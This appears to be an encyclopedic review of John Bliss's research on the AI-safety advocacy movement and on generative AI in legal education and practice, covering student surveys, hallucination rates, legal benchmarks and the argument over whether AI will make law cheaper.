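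The central dilemma of "Existential Advocacy" is whether the advocates should remain a small group or recruit widely. A small group may lack the public support and legitimacy that helped other movements, but a larger one may lose the habits that keep its attention on unlikely but enormous dangers. Many advocates feared that emotional campaigns would pull the movement towards smaller and nearer catastrophes. Most disliked films such as *Slaughterbots* (2017), made by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, in which swarms of tiny drones kill large numbers of people. Bliss may be less wary of emotion. The summary of his talk to McGill EA x Law lists fear of a terrible future among the tactics that effective altruists could use, but not certainty or a strong identity.

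Bliss expects the movement's culture to adapt and compromise as it grows. He recommends that the movement continue to diversify but keep a core of people who won't compromise on the priorities methodology. He leaves open how widely to recruit, and whether to work on public opinion or concentrate on connecting experts with lawmakers and judges. Keeping a strict core sounds like a sensible division of labour, but he doesn't explain who would decide when the core and the other members disagree. New members wouldn't make anyone more accountable if the core had the final say, but they could vote to work on something else if the decision were theirs.

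The second outcome is quite plausible. Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, doubts that complicated arguments about losing control of AI can sustain a mass movement. He expects organisers to draw on feelings people already have, such as the fear of losing their jobs, and so bring together people with very different aims. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) makes the opposite case, that a broader base may be the only way for the field to get what it wants.

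The public already supports regulation, according to polls cited in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. In 2025, 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI then developed more slowly, and 89% of people in Britain want an independent regulator with real powers. But agreeing with a pollster takes little effort. Social Change Lab, a research organisation that Bliss cites, had recommended building protest groups. In June 2025 it wrote in Waging Nonviolence that resistance to AI was still scattered and local, and hadn't joined up as the climate movement had.

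Campaigners have since tried harder to reach the public. AI safety groups had mostly worked behind the scenes, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* (2025), but the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that they now work with popular online creators. All the videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British non-profit, drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while a single video it paid for on another channel drew 1.6 million. ControlAI can therefore reach a large audience, but view counts don't measure how many viewers act afterwards. Campaigners have also continued to protest in the streets. In March 2026, demonstrators gathered outside the San Francisco office of the AI company Anthropic to oppose the race to build more powerful AI.

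Protest also carries the risks that the advocates associate with strong emotion. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat an activist allegedly made. Two protest groups, Stop AI and PauseAI, publicly condemned violence, and a single alleged threat is poor evidence about a whole movement. Small groups can also win without mass protest, as Encode, a non-profit that Sneha Revanur founded at fifteen, did when it helped to pass California's law. Bliss had imagined that young people might act on behalf of future generations, though through walkouts and sit-ins.

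Bliss continues to study the movement and teaches a course on AI safety law and policy at the University of Denver, according to the university. His chapter "From Fringe to Frontlines", which his curriculum vitae dates to 2025, traces the movement's evolution. It appears in *Contemporary Social Movements*, a collection on 33 movements edited by McAdam, Moss and Snow (2026). In 2024 Bliss was calling his forthcoming book "Against Extinction: The Rising Global Movement to Protect Humanity from Advanced AI". His current University of Denver curriculum vitae lists it as "The Maybe?! Movement: AI and the Politics of Deep Uncertainty", which Stanford University Press plans to publish in 2027. The old title had the clear enemy and cause to join that a mobilizing frame should have, but the new one emphasizes uncertainty.

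## Bliss on generative AI in legal practice and education

While Bliss was studying lawyers who want to make AI safe, he also began to study how AI affects lawyers' ordinary work. His main interest there is generative AI, tools such as ChatGPT that write text in response to a prompt. He has written a research blog on the subject since 2023 and teaches a course on AI and the future of the legal profession. Besides serving on the Colorado Senate's AI task force, he has co-chaired his law school's AI task force since 2025, according to the University of Denver. In *A Conversation with John Bliss*, Walters (2024) asked him whether his work on generative AI was a change of direction. Bliss said it partly was, but that he was still asking how lawyers can do the most good and how their role limits them.

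### Surveys of students and teachers

Bliss (2024), in *Teaching Law in the Age of Generative AI*, considered how law schools should prepare students now that AI could pass law school exams and the bar exam. He surveyed students who had used AI for some assignments in his first-year property course. He also surveyed law teachers across the United States, about 150 of whom responded.

The students' accounts were fairly consistent. At first, ChatGPT and similar tools amazed them with very polished answers that seemed to cover almost all the law. They were disappointed once they used the tools in their own work and noticed mistakes, weak arguments and poorly chosen sources. Later in the semester, their opinions fell between these two extremes, and they used AI, which one student called "another brain", mainly to brainstorm, find counterarguments or get past a blank page.

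Bliss pointed out that people notice these weaknesses only if they know the law well enough, which is a problem for first-year students. Some of his suggested exercises give them practice. In one, students evaluate AI-generated research or writing. Downing and Mendrykowski (2024), in *Generative AI & Law Schools*, a bibliography of early articles, found this to be one of the most common ways of bringing AI into a law class. Students typically look for errors, omissions and other weaknesses, and so have to take responsibility for an answer they didn't write. Bliss also suggests having a chatbot play the client while a student plays the lawyer, and having students create their own AI tutors and debate partners.

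The teachers were less familiar with the tools than the students. They supported teaching students to use AI and weigh its risks, but most, even strong supporters, said they were uninformed and unsure how to proceed. Bliss recommended that they start anyway. He accepted that teachers have good reasons to limit AI on some assignments, and that the right amount of AI use will vary across the curriculum.

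Neither survey is strong evidence about law schools in general. The students had all taken the same course. They were also answering their own professor about assignments he had designed, so they may have been kinder than they would have been to a stranger. The teachers chose whether to respond, and those interested in AI were probably more likely to do so. If so, law teachers as a whole knew even less about AI than these 150 did.

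The tools date from 2023, so the students' disappointment in particular may not have lasted as AI improved. Hanley (2025), who cites Bliss's article, compared writing about AI and legal education to building a house on a fault line during an earthquake.

Teachers seem to have remained unprepared for longer. In a Bloomberg Law survey reported in ABA Journal's *New lawyers are expected to be AI savvy, new study shows*, 76% of practising lawyers expected graduates to be able to check the citations in AI-generated material. Only 11% of faculty said their school required professors to take AI training, although two-thirds said it offered optional training on new technologies. ABA Journal's *Students say law school isn't prepping them to use AI in practice* describes an April 2026 Thomson Reuters Institute survey of 1,874 American law students. Only 30% of third-year students thought their school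 was preparing them to use AI in practice, and 48% of students said AI policies varied by professor.

Bliss has returned to the subject in "Reimagining Legal Education at the Dawn of Artificial Legal Intelligence", a chapter forthcoming in a research handbook on global legal education. In its subtitle, he proposes a "human-centric hybrid". He presented the chapter in Denver in April 2026 and at the Law and Society Association's meeting in San Francisco in May.

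### Learning and cheating

The teachers in the survey worried that students would rely on AI's answers instead of doing the work themselves. Bliss replied that his own students had repeatedly improved their prompts and checked the AI's answers rather than accepting the first one. Most of them said that this helped them understand legal doctrine.

This reply depends on the students' own judgment of how much they learned, and they couldn't know how much they would have learned without AI. They may also have gone back and forth with the AI because its first answers were poor, and students with a better tool would have less reason to do that.

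A later experiment gives Bliss firmer support. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, helped run a randomised trial in which law students synthesised legal materials, applied legal rules and revised their analysis. Students who used AI early in the process did better later, even when they no longer had it, according to *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, an American Arbitration Association podcast episode with Schwarcz. This surprised the researchers. The result suggests that AI can help students understand unfamiliar material, but not that they can safely use it at every stage. The episode also covers the risks of revising with AI.

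The other main worry was cheating. Bliss considers this worry valid because search engines, Microsoft Word and the legal databases Lexis and Westlaw all include generative AI, so some students will use it on a take-home exam whatever the rules are. He warned that tying an exam closely to what was taught, which many teachers thought would protect it, can backfire. In research he cited, AI wrote answers worth an A- or an A when given the instructor's own teaching notes. A student with good class notes might get similar results.

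Bliss thinks students can learn from using AI on exams that allow it. He compares them to Bart in an episode of The Simpsons, who writes notes on the bottom of his shoe to cheat on a history exam but doesn't need them, because he learned the material by writing it down. The comparison works for students who have to figure out what information the AI needs and then check its answer, but not for those who paste in the question and submit the reply, since they do nothing comparable to writing the notes.

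### What lawyers are for

Bliss hopes that AI will greatly widen access to justice. It could make lawyers more efficient or give legal help directly to people who can't afford a lawyer. He also thinks lawyers might be happier if AI took over repetitive tasks and left them more time for strategy and contact with people.

Some evidence already supported the first of these hopes. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, randomly assigned law students to do realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and graded the results blind. Students with GPT-4 were much faster on every kind of task, but the quality of their work improved only slightly and inconsistently. The least skilled students improved the most.

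Bliss takes seriously the possibility that AI will eventually do everything lawyers now do. That could make legal help abundant, but he thinks something might be lost, because lawyers do more than give legal advice. In his view, a lawyer is also a moral agent who represents the legal system to clients and connects them with it and with their rights. Suppose a landlord asks whether he can get away with keeping a tenant's deposit. A tool that only gives advice might estimate the chance that the tenant will sue, while a lawyer acting as a moral agent could tell him to give the money back.

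Bliss's description of the lawyer is partly an ideal, because many lawyers would act as hired guns instead, as he knows from his earlier research on professional identity. The description also doesn't explain why an AI system couldn't urge the landlord to return the deposit, or what would be missing if it did.

### Correcting claims in both directions

Bliss helped develop the Oak Academy for AI in the Legal Profession, a non-profit that teaches lawyers about current AI tools. He thought most discussion of AI among lawyers relied on outdated or inaccurate information, which made some too afraid of AI and others too impressed by it.

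Much of the fear concerned hallucinations, false statements that an AI presents as fact, such as citations to cases that don't exist. In early 2024, many people were sharing a study that found an extremely high rate of hallucinations on legal questions. Bliss considered the study rigorous, but it had tested GPT-3.5, which was by then a year out of date. He said rates were much lower for GPT-4 and the other models that legal software companies were adopting.

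Bliss's example of exaggeration is the widely repeated claim that GPT-4 scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam. Eric Martínez, who teaches at the Oak Academy, found that the comparison seemed to be with people who took the exam in February, many of whom had failed it before. Among first-time takers, the same performance was only at about the 60th percentile, and below the 50th on the essays.

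Bliss was too optimistic about AI legal research tools. As evidence that fears of hallucination were overblown, he cited the claim by the makers of Lexis+ AI that it was free of hallucinations. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested this tool and two competitors and found that they hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. A lawyer who believed the claim might have stopped checking the tool's answers. By Bliss's own standard, though, nobody should quote these figures as the rate for current tools.

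More recent results for legal AI vary widely depending on what they measure. In 2023, researchers compiled LegalBench, a set of 162 legal reasoning tasks. When the testing company Vals AI ran 92 models on it in December 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first with 87% accuracy, according to the Oregon State Bar's *Beyond the Hype*. In a blind study co-written by the Stanford law professor Julian Nyarko, law professors compared AI's answers with those of other law professors and preferred the AI's 75% of the time, according to Tipping the Scales' *Stanford Law Study*.

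Harvey, a company that sells AI to lawyers, found that leading models completed less than 10% of the tasks in its own benchmark. It counted a task as complete only if the work met every requirement. If a model has an independent 90% chance of meeting each of 20 requirements, it will meet all of them only about 12% of the time (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12). So a model can do most of a job well and still usually fail. The standard is harsh but reasonable for legal work, because a lawyer who doesn't know which requirement the model missed has to check them all. Harvey ran these tests before the models of autumn 2026 came out, so its figure probably understates what AI can do now.

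In early 2024 Bliss said that AI might be advancing quickly towards "legal AGI", meaning AI able to do legal work in general, but that progress might also soon slow down. The title of another of his papers, "The Epistemics of Legal Futurism: Lawyers at the Horizon of Artificial Legal Intelligence", suggests an interest in how people come to know, or think they know, what AI will do to law. He presented the paper in Denver in June 2024, and Bliss (2024) listed it as a work in progress that December. It was under review in July 2026.

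### Whether better AI will make law cheaper

Even very capable AI might not widen access to justice as Bliss hopes. In *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue that the legal system's rules and structure are obstacles to this. They distinguish legal outputs, such as motions and contracts, from the outcomes clients want, such as winning a case. AI makes outputs cheaper, but the outcome of a dispute often depends on whether a client's lawyer does better work than the other side's.

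Suppose each side in a lawsuit spends $50,000 on ten motions, and AI then cuts the cost of a motion from $5,000 to $2,500. If one side files twenty motions, the other may have to file twenty as well. Both would then spend $50,000 again, with roughly the same chance of winning as before.

Curl and colleagues see a precedent in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when the two sides exchange documents. Computers made documents easier to search but also produced far more of them, and lawyers used this to drive up their opponents' costs. In a survey of very large American companies, average spending on big lawsuits rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. These figures are suggestive at best because they cover all litigation costs, not only discovery, and Curl and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on cause is limited.

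Another obstacle is that people want humans to decide cases and to understand the contracts they sign. If AI floods the courts with legal work, judges will have to take longer or hand more of it to assistants.

The remaining obstacle is regulation. In the United States, only licensed lawyers may apply the law to someone's particular circumstances, and it is unclear whether an AI tool that does so breaks this rule. Curl and colleagues describe the case of Upsolve, a non-profit that trained volunteers to help people respond to debt collection lawsuits in New York. The state has a simple form for this, but it includes the option to invoke "laches", an objection that the other side waited too long. Upsolve feared that helping with the form might count as practising law without a licence, and asked a federal court for protection. It won at first, but an appeals court threw out the ruling because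 the judge had applied the wrong legal test. An AI tool for the same purpose could face the same problem.

Debt cases are also where Bliss's hope looks most realistic. More than 70% of defendants lose because they never respond, even though many of the claims against them have no merit. A tool that helped them file a response could change the result without setting off an arms race, at least at first, because only one side now does any legal work. Curl and colleagues also accept that AI could cut costs by taking over administration. In a 2017 study they cite, lawyers spent only 2.3 hours of an eight-hour day on billable work, and much of the rest went on finding clients, paperwork and collecting payment.

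Bliss's view of the lawyer as a moral agent could support the licensing rules, which keep a human between the client and the law. But most people who lose a debt case by default have no lawyer, so without an AI tool they would often get no help.
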